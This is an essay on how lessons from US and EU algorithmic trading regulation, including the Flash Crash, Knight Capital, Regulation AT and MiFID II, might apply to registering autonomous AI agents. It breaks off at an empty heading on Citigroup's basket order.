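# Registering autonomous AI agents: lessons from algorithmic trading rules

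## Algorithmic trading and why regulators wanted a register

In algorithmic trading, a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. It took about twenty years to become the normal way to trade on US futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those exchanges, found that automated systems were on at least one side of more than 60 percent of futures volume in roughly the two years to October 2014 (CFTC, 2015). Even in agricultural contracts, the share was at least 38 percent.

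Older trading rules were written for people shouting orders in a trading pit. Regulators in the United States and the European Union both looked for a way to register the firms behind trading programs. The CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in 2015 and withdrew it in 2020. The EU's rules, part of a directive known as MiFID II, have applied since January 2018. Some legislators now want registers for AI agents, and algorithmic trading is probably the closest thing to a trial of the idea. A US Senate bill of July 2026, S. 5051, would create a register for companies that provide such agents to consumers.

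### Fast programs and direct access

Much algorithmic trading is routine. For example, a pension fund may want to buy 50,000 shares before the market closes. One large order would push the price up, so the fund uses a program to buy in small lots through the afternoon. A person chooses the share and the total quantity, and the program decides when to buy and how large each lot should be. The CFTC's proposed definition of algorithmic trading covered this case because it excluded an order only if a person entered every detail and no program had any discretion afterwards.

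High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that relies on very fast connections and sends very many messages a day. An airport currency booth buys euros at one price, sells them at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. A high-frequency firm can do the same with a futures contract, changing both prices many times a second. One exchange group reported a median time of 52 microseconds (millionths of a second) for taking in an order. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) describes the term as broad, with no precise legal definition. The CFTC avoided the need for one by proposing the same controls for fast and slow programs.

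Direct electronic access lets a trader's orders reach the exchange without a broker handling each one. It is like an employee driving through a toll gate on the company's tag, where the company pays but nobody there approves the trip first. Regulators defined it differently. The CFTC meant orders that do not pass through the clearing broker on their way to the exchange. The EU's definition also includes orders that pass through the broker's systems without anyone there handling them.

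### The path of an order

A firm that trades wheat futures with its own money might use a program that detects a price that fits its strategy and creates an order to sell 20 contracts. Before the order leaves the firm, a pre-trade control (an automatic check that can block an order) can compare the size with a maximum, the price with a permitted range, and the number of messages sent in the last second with a cap. If the program as a whole is malfunctioning, the firm's staff can use a kill function, which cancels all of its outstanding orders at once.

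The order then goes to the firm's clearing broker. The broker guarantees the trade and has to pay if the firm cannot, so it has its own reason to check the order. It can reject an order that would take the firm past its credit or position limit, or cut the firm off altogether. The order finally reaches the exchange, which can refuse the order, slow down a sender who floods it with messages, cancel a firm's orders when the connection drops, or pause the market for everyone. Once the exchange has matched the order with a buyer, undoing the trade is much harder than stopping the order would have been.

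When a trader has direct electronic access, the broker learns of an order too late to block it. The Futures Industry Association, a trade body, told the CFTC that this left the exchange and the trader as "the only consistent opportunity for risk control". The CFTC's answer was to have the exchange build controls that the broker could set. Most commenters on the question wanted checks at the trader, the broker and the exchange, though the association also warned that several almost identical limits could confuse traders and risk managers.

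The regulator does not handle orders itself, so it cannot stop one in the fraction of a second available. It can only require someone who does handle the order to stop it, and for that it needs to know who they are and have some legal authority over them.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss, closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, published a joint report that October. It traced the fall to a single sale of E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index.

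*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's timeline and adds an analysis of every account that traded the E-mini contract. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a holding of shares. The program aimed to account for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it would sell faster when other traders panicked and volume rose. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the group could instead have sold the contracts as one negotiated block, given the job to a broker or managed the sale by hand.

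High-frequency traders and other short-term dealers bought some of the contracts at first, but they could hold few more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders together never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, against the 75,000 on offer. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb.

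Shares did worse because they trade in many places at once. The New York Stock Exchange had halted automatic trading in some of the falling stocks, but orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. More than two minutes after the E-mini had resumed trading, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent, according to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

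In April 2015, five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of having helped to unbalance the market with orders that he never meant to fill. Sarao worked through his own small company and used commercially available software, according to the *Sarao criminal complaint*. A court order reported by Hedgeweek found that his program's orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market on the day of the crash. He changed them more than 81,000 times, and they produced trades in only 81 contracts. Sarao admitted the manipulation in a settlement that the CFTC (2016) announced. It is harder to say how much of the crash was due to him and how much to the $4.1 billion sale. The CFTC alleged only that he had contributed to the conditions for the crash.

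A register would have added little to what investigators could find out about the big seller. The CFTC already received trade records with account identifiers from the exchange, and the joint report came out within five months. The program's design failed, and the control that worked belonged to the exchange. A register with duties attached might have forced the seller to build in some limit, but it would have had to be the right one. A check that compares each order with the latest price may well pass every order in a falling market, since the price falls along with the orders. Registering Sarao would have given the CFTC his name and perhaps a right to see his records, but someone would still have had to notice his orders.

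### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in US shares, with about a tenth of all trading in listed stocks. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes in unusual detail what happened to the firm on 1 August 2012.

Knight had rewritten part of its order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to different markets. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and it had not retested Power Peg since. In late July 2012 a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written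 procedure requiring one to do so.

When the market opened, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which no longer had a working counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. Other investors were affected too, as the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

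From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring screen did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. While the router was still trading, staff tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

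Registration could not have changed any of this, because Knight was already registered with the SEC and belonged to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body. It was also subject to the SEC's Market Access Rule, which since July 2011 had required brokers to keep controls against such erroneous orders. Knight had reviewed its own compliance and concluded that it met the rule, but its written description of its controls was incomplete and in places wrong. Its chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" for compliance, not that its controls worked. The SEC, which later reached a $12 million settlement with Knight, thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. An enforced duty to test and double-check looks much more useful here than registration.

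### Why proprietary firms stood outside

Proprietary firms trade their own money. US law has mostly required registration of people who hold customers' funds or trade on customers' behalf, and a proprietary firm does neither. If its program goes wrong, the firm is the first to lose money, and there is no client to protect. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) still followed this reasoning when it objected to registering firms that "did not hold customer funds or otherwise intermediate futures markets".

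The futures markets had one exception. In 1992 Congress required floor traders, who bought and sold for themselves in the exchange's pits, to register. The statute covered any pit, ring, post "or other place" that an exchange provides for trading, and the CFTC accepted in 1993 that this could include some people trading by computer. But the pits still dominated, and Congress had given the agency 180 days to write a rule, so the CFTC registered the traders on the physical floor and put off the electronic ones. It didn't propose a rule for electronic traders until 2015. In the meantime, a trader who moved from the pit to a screen could carry on the same business without having to register.

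By then the CFTC estimated that about a hundred proprietary firms were running algorithms in its markets, some of them already registered for other reasons. The stock market also had a gap, because an old exemption meant for exchange floor members who did a little trading elsewhere let some proprietary firms avoid joining FINRA. The SEC proposed narrowing that exemption in March 2015.

The CFTC wanted to close the gap because it planned to make every firm with direct electronic access run pre-trade controls, test its software and keep records, and to tie those duties to registration. If only firms already registered had to comply, others with the same kind of software and connection to the exchange would escape. I think this is a fair argument, but the accidents support it less directly than one might expect. A mutual fund group ran the selling program in 2010, and Knight was a registered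 broker. Only Sarao resembles the traders the CFTC wanted to register, and his offence was manipulation rather than a malfunction. The CFTC was reasoning by analogy that what had happened at Knight could happen at any firm with similar technology.

### Registration, authorisation and notification

People often use "register" loosely for three different arrangements. Registration requires people to join an official list and take on certain duties in order to carry on an activity. Car owners, for example, need a number plate and must take on duties such as insurance. Authorisation is stricter, because an authority assesses applicants before it grants permission, as with a driving test. Notification is the least strict, because people only have to inform the authority and can start without waiting for approval, as when they tell the tax office about a new business.

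The choice between notification, registration and authorisation determines what the authority can do. Notification tells it who is active, but does not by itself give it the power to refuse anyone. Registration can be withdrawn from a firm that neglects its duties. Authorisation lets the authority reject an applicant at the start, but it requires staff who can judge applications and delays everyone who applies. Real systems mix the three. The SEC has to grant a US broker's registration before the broker can open for business, which makes this registration close to authorisation. Under MiFID II, an investment firm needs authorisation and must also notify its supervisor that it trades by algorithm.

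### Trading algorithms and AI agents

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. Asked to arrange a business trip, an agent might compare flights, pay for one, book a hotel and e-mail the client about the new meeting time. The provider is the company that builds or offers the agent, and the deployer uses it for its own purposes or for customers. Trading has a similar split, since some firms write their own programs and others, such as Sarao's, buy them.

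Agents and trading algorithms can both act faster than a supervisor can follow, both act for someone who has not approved each step, and both can harm people who never agreed to deal with them, as Knight's router did to other investors. But a trading program only places, changes and cancels orders, so caps on size, price and message rate can prevent a good deal of what might go wrong. An agent's tasks are open-ended, and no comparable set of numerical limits defines a safe e-mail or a safe change to a company's database. Every futures order also has to go through an exchange that can refuse it, whereas an agent may work through a bank, an airline's website and a mail server that have no common operator. An agent's behaviour also depends on a general model, which another company may have trained and may later update, and a small change in wording can change how the agent responds. Good results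 on one task are therefore weaker evidence about the next one than they would be for a program that only sells wheat futures.

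## The US attempt to register algorithmic traders, 2013 to 2024

The CFTC spent nearly seven years on its plan to register algorithmic traders but never put it into force. The SEC later adopted a similar rule for the markets it regulates, and a court struck it down within ten months.

### From questions to a proposal

In September 2013, about a year after Knight Capital's losses, the CFTC published a concept release, a set of questions an agency asks before it decides whether to write a rule. The CFTC asked 124 questions, which covered 23 possible safeguards, from limits on order size to kill functions, and whether every firm that traded its own money by algorithm should register. It was worried that firms competing on speed would weaken their own checks to save time. It received 43 comments.

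The CFTC counted seven opponents of registration, including the Futures Industry Association (FIA), CME Group and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They thought the CFTC would learn little from a register, since exchanges already recorded who sent each order and a separate rule would soon reveal more about who owned each account. The Chicago Fed suggested that traders with direct access register with the exchange instead. Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, two groups that campaign for stricter financial rules, supported registration. Americans for Financial Reform argued that CFTC staff needed stronger powers to investigate trading systems, starting with those of high-frequency firms. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body for hedge funds, also supported registration for traders with direct access.

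The CFTC approved its proposal in November 2015 by three votes to none. Its chairman, Timothy Massad, cited a staff estimate that unregistered traders with direct electronic access did about 35 percent of all futures trading. These traders would have to register as "floor traders", the old category for people who traded in the pits, and join the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body. They would have the same duties as firms already registered with the CFTC. They would send a yearly report to every exchange they used, giving the exact settings of their controls, and the exchange would have to find and correct any that were too weak. The CFTC also wanted firms to keep their source code ready for inspection.

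The vote was unanimous, but the commissioners disagreed a good deal about the plan. Commissioner Sharon Bowen called it a "starter home" and wanted more information in the annual reports. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo, the only Republican of the three, voted to publish it but had "serious doubts". He pointed out that the CFTC could cite only three disruptions in US markets in five and a half years, and that two of them had happened in the stock market, which it does not regulate. He also thought firms had every reason to protect their own capital without a rule. Knight's case weakens that argument, because Knight had the same reason and still failed to protect its capital.

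### Who wrote to the CFTC, and what they wanted

The proposal drew 54 comment letters. The revised proposal, CFTC (2016), lists the writers in 50 entries. Nine are exchanges or exchange groups, and about as many are private individuals. Three are campaign groups: Better Markets, Americans for Financial Reform and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy. Most of the others are trading firms, their trade associations, software suppliers, or companies that use futures to protect themselves against price changes.

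The exchanges mostly wanted the CFTC to set broad goals and let them work out the details. They especially disliked having to correct traders' control settings, because they doubted they had the technical ability to judge those settings. An exchange can see that a firm has capped its orders at 500 contracts, but may not know enough about the firm's strategy to tell whether 500 is sensible.

Trading firms and their associations objected to the cost and to how much the CFTC wanted to do at once. FIA thought the package could take several years to put in place and asked for separate rules on controls, testing and registration. CTC, a trading firm, complained that the testing requirements did not match how firms develop software. Energy and farming companies feared that the CFTC would treat them as algorithmic traders because they used some simple automation. Software suppliers did not want to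 hand over their code.

The campaign groups had the opposite complaint. Commissioner Rostin Behnam later cited their letters as an example of comments that had found the plan too "principles-based", meaning that it left too much to the firms.

On 10 June 2016 CFTC staff held a day-long public roundtable on the most disputed parts of the plan. Eighteen organisations took part, including CME Group, several banks and large trading firms, KCG (formed by Knight's merger with a rival), and the European regulator ESMA. Americans for Financial Reform was the only campaign group. The CFTC then reopened the comment period for two weeks and received 19 more letters, again mostly from the industry. Bart Chilton, a former CFTC commissioner who publicly opposed giving the government source code, also wrote. Better Markets wanted any registration threshold to reflect how often a firm traded as well as how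 much.

When it withdrew the plan in 2020, the CFTC described all 19 of these letters as having "expressed concern". This is true, but it groups Better Markets, which wanted a stronger rule, with firms that wanted a weaker one or none. In summarizing the 54 earlier letters, the CFTC likewise mentioned only opposition. The letters show that the industry disliked the plan, but they are poor evidence of what the wider public thought, because few people outside the industry have the time or knowledge to comment on nearly 500 pages of futures regulation.

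### The revision of November 2016

The CFTC conceded many points. In the revised plan, only firms above a trading threshold had to register, and a trader could delegate its pre-trade controls to its broker. A short annual certificate replaced the detailed report to exchanges. Staff could see source code only if the commissioners voted to demand it. The CFTC also considered postponing some of the exchanges' new duties to a later rule.

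Massad still thought registration was necessary to make sure the biggest traders followed the basic rules. He noted that ten firms had accounted for about 60 percent of trading in British pound futures on the evening after the UK voted to leave the European Union. Bowen, who had met cattle producers worried about the effect of algorithms on livestock prices, suggested testing tighter restrictions in one or two small markets.

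Giancarlo voted no this time because of the proposal's source code provisions, although he usually supported publishing proposals so that people could comment, even when he had substantial objections. The CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, which the owner can challenge. He argued that the new plan would give the owner no say. He acknowledged that the narrower registration requirement and the simpler controls were improvements, but complained that the CFTC could have saved a lot of time by writing a sensible proposal in the first place.

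The vote, on 4 November 2016, was two to one. Four days later Donald Trump won the presidential election, and in January Giancarlo became acting chairman. Comments had been due on 24 January 2017, but the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2017) extended the deadline to 1 May. Giancarlo and Bowen voted for the extension and Massad abstained. The CFTC received 27 letters on the revised plan. Commenters again complained that the rules were too detailed, that the controls might overlap, and that the benefits did not justify the costs. The CFTC then did nothing with the plan for about three years.

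### The withdrawal

On 25 June 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT by three votes to two, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). The three Republicans voted in favour and the two Democrats against. The majority specifically rejected registering new classes of trader, demanding source code without a subpoena, and prescribing detailed controls.

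Heath Tarbert, by then CFTC chairman, credited the plan with starting a healthy discussion. But he thought it wrongly assumed that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, since a person can also do damage by typing the wrong number. He argued that exchanges understood the risks better than the CFTC did and had good reason to control them. He also warned that a list of controls written in 2015 would go out of date. Futures volumes had since grown by more than half, and markets had just been through record volatility.

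Some of this criticism fits the first version of the plan better than the second. The 2016 revision had extended pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, including those that people entered by hand. The list of required controls was short, with little beyond basic order limits and a kill function. The CFTC had left the actual numbers to firms and exchanges, which could add other controls as technology changed, so the rule would not have gone out of date very quickly.

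Commissioner Brian Quintenz went further than Tarbert. He believed market incentives already dealt with many, if not all, of the risks, and that exchanges and firms kept improving their controls because no detailed rule constrained them. FIA had found in surveys that such controls had become widespread since 2010. Quintenz also thought taking source code without a subpoena was probably unconstitutional.

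Behnam replied that problems with automated trading had continued while the CFTC did nothing. He did not think disliking "one or even a few" ideas justified throwing away the rest. The vote itself also troubled him. Commissioners had sometimes voted to publish proposals they did not fully support, to keep discussion going, and he thought they might stop if a later majority could formally repudiate the result. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far", but he wanted to keep its approach of finding where risks arose and putting controls there. He thought any adequate system had to include traders, because they were the source of the orders.

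### The Eurodollar surge of 2019

Events eight months earlier had tested the majority's claim that exchanges already had the risks under control. Eurodollar futures, which followed short-term US interest rates, were one of the world's biggest futures markets. Osipovich (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Futures Exchange Reins In Runaway Trading Algorithms* that the volume of data from this market had grown tenfold in two months. The extra data strained trading systems and led to complaints. It subsided on 28 October 2019, after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange took emergency measures.

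Trading had not grown to match. Daily Maverick (2019) explains that most of the data consisted of messages about changes to quotes, which are offers to buy or sell. ForexLive (2019) attributes the growth in data to a loop between the algorithms of two firms, each trying to be the biggest player in the market. One was Emergent Trading, a small Chicago firm. Having the largest quote gave a trader a speed advantage worth competing for. The blog post *Fundamentally Rigged* quotes Emergent's founder, Brandon Richardson, from the newspaper's report as saying that the trader with the largest quote heard about a trade 10 to 20 millionths of a second before the trader with the next largest.

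A passage in a forum thread started by ETJ (2019) describes the fight between the trading programs of Emergent and a rival firm. If Emergent offered 2,000 contracts, its rival would offer 2,010 a split second later. The programs kept topping each other's offers until they reached the maximum size, then dropped back and began again, several times a second. Messages in the exchange's interest-rate futures rose from about 50 million a day to more than half a billion. Richardson estimated that the two firms sent 90 percent of the messages during the surge.

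Tarbert and Quintenz could fairly say that the exchange fixed the problem. It raised its penalties for excessive messages and threatened to cut off repeat offenders, whom it could identify without a federal register. But this took about two months. The episode also weakens the case for relying on firms' own incentives. According to Richardson, the way the exchange sent out its data rewarded each firm for sending more messages, while everyone else had to cope with the traffic.

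It is less clear that Regulation AT would have helped. Behnam thought that a CFTC requirement for message limits "could well have prevented this event", but the exchange already had such limits and responded by making the penalties for breaking them harsher. Under Regulation AT, each firm would have set its own cap, and two firms that believed they gained from sending millions of messages would probably have set theirs high. Testing the programs might also have found no faults, because both were doing what their owners wanted.

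In the same month, Marquette Trading Partners started trading lean hog futures with an untested system. FX News Group's *CME fines Marquette Trading for deploying untested ATS* reports that the firm paid a fine to settle the exchange's allegations. The exchange relied on general rules against failing to supervise staff and harming the exchange's interests. It therefore didn't need a CFTC testing rule to punish a careless trader, but it could do so only after the system had entered the market.

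### The Electronic Trading Risk Principles

On the day it withdrew Regulation AT, the CFTC proposed a much shorter replacement, the Electronic Trading Risk Principles. These give exchanges three duties:

- to have rules for their traders that prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading;
- to run their own pre-trade controls on all electronic orders;
- to tell the CFTC promptly about any significant disruption.

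An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for the purpose, and the CFTC makes the final decision on whether they are. Traders do not have to register. Under the principles, the CFTC has no direct contact with them and instead supervises the exchange, which supervises the traders.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) reports that the CFTC adopted the final rule on 8 December 2020 by four votes to one, with Behnam against. Berkovitz supported it as "an incremental step" in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020). Exchanges had until 12 July 2021 to comply, according to FindKnowDo's *Effective and Compliance Dates Set for CFTC Rule Amendments*.

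Critics doubted that the rules would change much. Markets Media's *FIA Praises CFTC for Electronic Trading and Bankruptcy Rules* quotes Better Markets, which called them "largely redundant measures masquerading as meaningful action". The CFTC had itself written in its proposal that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks. Behnam also saw a danger that an exchange could satisfy the CFTC for years and then be punished after an accident, because nobody had spelled out what a reasonable design was.

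The CFTC has shown little sign so far of using the principles in this way, and it does not appear to have brought a public case against an exchange for breaching them. The exchanges have kept adjusting their own rules. In May 2021 CME Group extended its limit on excessive messages to all its futures and options, according to FX News Group's *CME Group to expand Globex Excessive Messaging Threshold*. A firm that sends more than 10 million messages in a day in one group of products, and more than 500 for each contract it trades, may have to pay $10,000 and face further measures. The change came two months before the deadline for complying with the principles, but CME already had the limit for some products and might well have extended it anyway.

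### The SEC's dealer rule

The SEC instead tried to widen an existing registration requirement. US law requires anyone who deals in securities as a business to register as a dealer, but exempts a "trader", who buys and sells for their own account and not as part of a regular business. Some high-frequency firms had come to behave much like dealers without registering. In February 2024 the SEC voted three to two to adopt a rule that would have counted more of them as dealers.

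The rule would cover a firm that regularly offered to buy and sell the same security at or near the best prices, or that made most of its revenue from the gap between buying and selling prices or from the incentives that trading venues pay for such offers. Firms with less than $50 million in assets were exempt. The SEC estimated that up to 43 firms might have to register. Registration would bring heavy duties, including holding a minimum amount of capital and usually joining FINRA.

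Hedge fund associations sued in Texas, and two cryptocurrency groups brought a separate case there. One of the hedge fund associations, AIMA, had in 2013 supported registering futures traders with direct access. The two positions may be compatible, because a hedge fund may not mind being on a list of traders, but a capital requirement designed for dealers could force it to change its whole business.

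In November 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor struck down the rule in both cases. He held that the SEC had exceeded its powers because its definition of a dealer nearly erased the distinction Congress had drawn between dealers and traders. In his reading of the law, dealers are in the business of serving customers, and a firm does not become a dealer just because others find its offers useful. The SEC appealed in January 2025 and dropped the appeal the next month, after the change of administration.

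The SEC had more success with the narrower change it had proposed in 2015. In August 2023 it cut back an exemption that had let some proprietary trading firms avoid joining FINRA. These firms were already registered with the SEC, so the SEC did not have to redefine "dealer".

### Why the attempts failed

Regulation AT most likely failed because the CFTC asked for too much at once, spent a year cutting the plan down, and lost its majority before it could finish. The reasons the CFTC gave in 2020 explain only part of the failure.

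The plan's wide scope hurt it badly early on by giving farming companies and small traders a reason to side with the large firms against it. The 2016 threshold solved much of this problem. But by 2020 the majority opposed registering any new class of trader, whatever its size, so a better threshold would not have won them over.

The demand for source code probably did more harm. It gave critics an argument about property and privacy that people could follow without knowing anything about futures. It is also the only issue that clearly lost the plan a vote, since Giancarlo accepted publication in 2015 but refused in 2016, giving the code as his main reason. But as Behnam pointed out, the later majority could have dropped this demand and kept the rest of the plan. It did not, which suggests that it objected to more than the source code demand.

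The complaint about prescriptive detail is fair for the plan's testing and staffing rules but weak for its pre-trade controls, which left firms plenty of freedom. The testing and staffing rules regulated firms' internal operations much more closely, requiring separate computer environments for developing software and specifying what staff training had to cover.

The change of administration best explains the timing. Both contested votes on Regulation AT followed party lines, and the plan stalled once Giancarlo took over. But the change of administration is only a partial explanation, because Behnam himself led the CFTC from January 2021 to January 2025 and did not revive the plan. The Risk Principles were already in place by then, and reviving registration would have meant another long fight with the industry over a problem that had caused no recent disaster in the futures markets.

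Legal authority decided the outcome only for the SEC. No court ruled on the CFTC's Regulation AT, and the CFTC had a stronger case than the SEC because the statute's definition of a floor trader was not limited to the trading pits. A similar rule would be riskier today because in June 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The CFTC would now have to persuade a judge that its reading was the best one. Congress can avoid this problem by stating in the law who must register, as S. 5051 would do for providers of consumer AI agents.

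## How the EU rules have worked in practice

### Germany's early licence

The German parliament adopted the High-Frequency Trading Act in February 2013, several months before the CFTC published its 124 questions. A legal note on Mondaq says the Act largely anticipated MiFID II, which the EU was still negotiating. The Act required high-frequency traders on German exchanges to have a licence. According to FIA's *Regulating automated trading* (2014), it also limited how many orders a firm could send for each trade, introduced fees for overusing an exchange's systems, and required firms to mark orders that came from an algorithm.

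Martin Haferkorn of Goethe University in Frankfurt compared large companies' share prices on Deutsche Börse, Euronext Paris and a rival platform, BATS Chi-X. According to a summary of his study, *High-Frequency Trading and Its Role in Fragmented Markets*, prices on Deutsche Börse and BATS Chi-X drifted further apart when the Act came in. High-frequency traders usually narrow such gaps by buying a share where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive, so the Act may have discouraged some useful trading.

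The effect is hard to attribute to the licence in particular, because the order limits and fees began at around the same time. Eurex Repo's *Balancing regulatory requirements* dates the licence duty to November 2013 and February 2014, and the order limits and fees to December 2013. Closing small price gaps takes a lot of orders, so the fees alone could have had this effect. Haferkorn's result concerns the everyday quality of prices and doesn't show whether the Act made a runaway program less likely.

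### What a firm has to do under MiFID II

The EU normally lets people trade their own money without authorisation, but MiFID II removes this exemption for some of them, as ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) explains. For example, a Dutch firm that trades its own money in Amsterdam and Paris needs authorisation as an investment firm if it is a member of either exchange or uses a high-frequency technique. MiFID II defines such a technique by fast connections, orders without human intervention and a minimum rate of messages, so using an ordinary algorithm does not by itself trigger the requirement. Until the EU changed the law in 2024, the firm would also have needed authorisation if it traded through a broker's direct electronic access.

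An authorised firm is subject to capital requirements and general supervision as well as the rules on algorithms. The firm must then notify the Dutch authority that it trades by algorithm, and the French authority too, because it does so in Paris. The Dutch authority can ask for details of the firm's strategies, limits and tests, and can share the answers with the French authority. Some exchange members that do not need authorisation, such as certain commodity firms, must also notify the authorities.

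Once a year the firm reviews its algorithms, how it approves them, who is accountable for them and what it would do if its systems failed, and judges for itself whether it complies with Article 17 of MiFID II. It must keep a record of the result, but when ESMA reviewed the rules, the firm had no general duty to send that record to anyone.

A broker that offers direct electronic access must be an authorised investment firm or bank. It makes its own notifications, checks its clients' systems every year and is responsible for the orders those clients send under its name.

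### Who came forward

ESMA collected figures from 18 national authorities for its review. They had received notifications from 246 firms as home authorities, and 911 notifications as authorities for trading venues (exchanges and similar platforms). The average firm was therefore active on about four venues. The country figures for venue notifications add up to 872, not 911. Germany had by far the most, with 81 home firms and 288 venue notifications.

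The Belgian figures show why a firm has to notify both its home authority and the authority of the venue where it trades. Two algorithmic trading firms had notified the Belgian authority as their home authority, but 58 had notified it because they traded on a Belgian venue. If firms had notified only their home authorities, the Belgian authority would have had to learn from other countries' authorities about nearly all the firms running algorithms in its market.

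Although high-frequency trading made up about 60 percent of share trading on the venues ESMA surveyed, the authorities could not name anyone who had needed authorisation only because of it. ESMA was not surprised, because a firm that competes on speed will almost always be a member of an exchange or have direct electronic access, either of which already required authorisation. The special rule for high-frequency traders was therefore redundant, at least for firms based in the EU.

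It is less clear how many firms should have notified but didn't. On the largest venues, typically 42 to 60 percent of members had notified that they traded by algorithm, but on some regional exchanges the share was below 10 percent. Members there may have traded by hand, or they may not have realised that the rules applied to them. ESMA warned that the number of notifications might not fully reflect the number of firms. Very few exchange members outside the authorisation system had notified, while some non-EU firms had notified without being required to.

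### What ESMA wanted to change

ESMA published its review in September 2021, after a public consultation. The vast majority of respondents thought the rules worked well on the whole, and ESMA saw no need to revise them substantially. Many noted that EU markets had kept working during the violent price movements at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. This evidence is fairly weak because most of it is opinion from firms and exchanges that had already paid to comply and did not want to pay for changes. Several asked ESMA to change nothing without a robust cost-benefit analysis.

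ESMA's boldest proposal was to stop requiring authorisation from people who traded only their own money and needed it only because they had direct electronic access. It thought the costs of full authorisation outweighed the benefits, though it quantified neither. It also thought the broker's duties were enough to deal with the risk. Every respondent agreed. High-frequency traders would still need authorisation, however they reached the exchange.

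In return, ESMA wanted brokers to give the authorities an annually updated list of everyone to whom they provided direct electronic access. Brokers only had to report that they offered the service, and they did not always know who was using it. A client could pass its access on to its own clients, and the detailed EU rules, RTS 6, required the broker to tell those clients' orders apart but not to know who the clients were. Most respondents thought a list would be a burden, since authorities could find the names in the trade reports that firms already sent. ESMA replied that those reports could miss a user who traded on behalf of someone else.

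The EU rules left a bigger gap for firms from outside the EU. A high-frequency trader in Amsterdam needed EU authorisation, while a competitor in Chicago faced only the national rules of the country where it traded, if there were any. ESMA found that these national rules varied a lot. Some governments were reluctant to introduce them for fear of sending business to exchanges elsewhere in the EU. ESMA proposed that high-frequency firms from outside the EU should need authorisation too, unless their home country supervised them to an equivalent standard.

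Most respondents opposed requiring foreign high-frequency firms to be authorised, and some warned that these firms would leave and take their trading with them. ESMA answered that some countries already required some form of authorisation from such firms, apparently without any fundamental loss of trading. ESMA gave no figures, but it was at least describing what had happened, while its opponents were making a prediction.

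ESMA's other proposals were more modest:

- It drew up a standard form for notifications, because national authorities were asking for different things, and wanted firms to notify "without undue delay".
- It wanted firms to send their self-assessments to the authority, but only every two years. The assessments varied so much in detail that authorities found them hard to compare, and ESMA wanted proper checks instead of a bare statement of compliance. It had also planned a standard format, but dropped the idea after a slight majority of respondents objected.
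- It wanted to extend some of the rules, including the kill function, to dealers that use algorithms to quote prices to clients outside an exchange.

### What the EU changed in 2024

The EU adopted the proposal that everyone had liked and removed the authorisation requirement for people who trade only their own money through direct electronic access, as A&O Shearman's *EU MiFID II Review Package Published* confirms. The requirement still applies to members of exchanges, except non-financial companies that trade to manage their cash or reduce their business risks (Better Regulation, *Article 1 Amendments to Directive 2014/65/EU*, 2024). The change entered into force on 28 March 2024, and member states had until 29 September 2025 to put it into national law (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024).

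The 2024 package does not appear to include authorisation for high-frequency firms from outside the EU. The self-assessment was still annual in early 2026.

The CFTC had wanted direct electronic access to be the main reason for requiring a trader to register. The EU required authorisation on that basis for six years, then stopped. This counts against the CFTC's design, but only slightly, because EU authorisation is a heavier burden than the registration the CFTC had in mind. While ESMA wanted to stop authorising these traders, it was also asking for a list of them, so it evidently still wanted to know who they were.

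The change also makes the definition of high-frequency trading more important than it was in 2021. A fast trader with direct electronic access used to need authorisation for two reasons, its access and its speed, but now speed may be the only one.

### Citigroup's basket order

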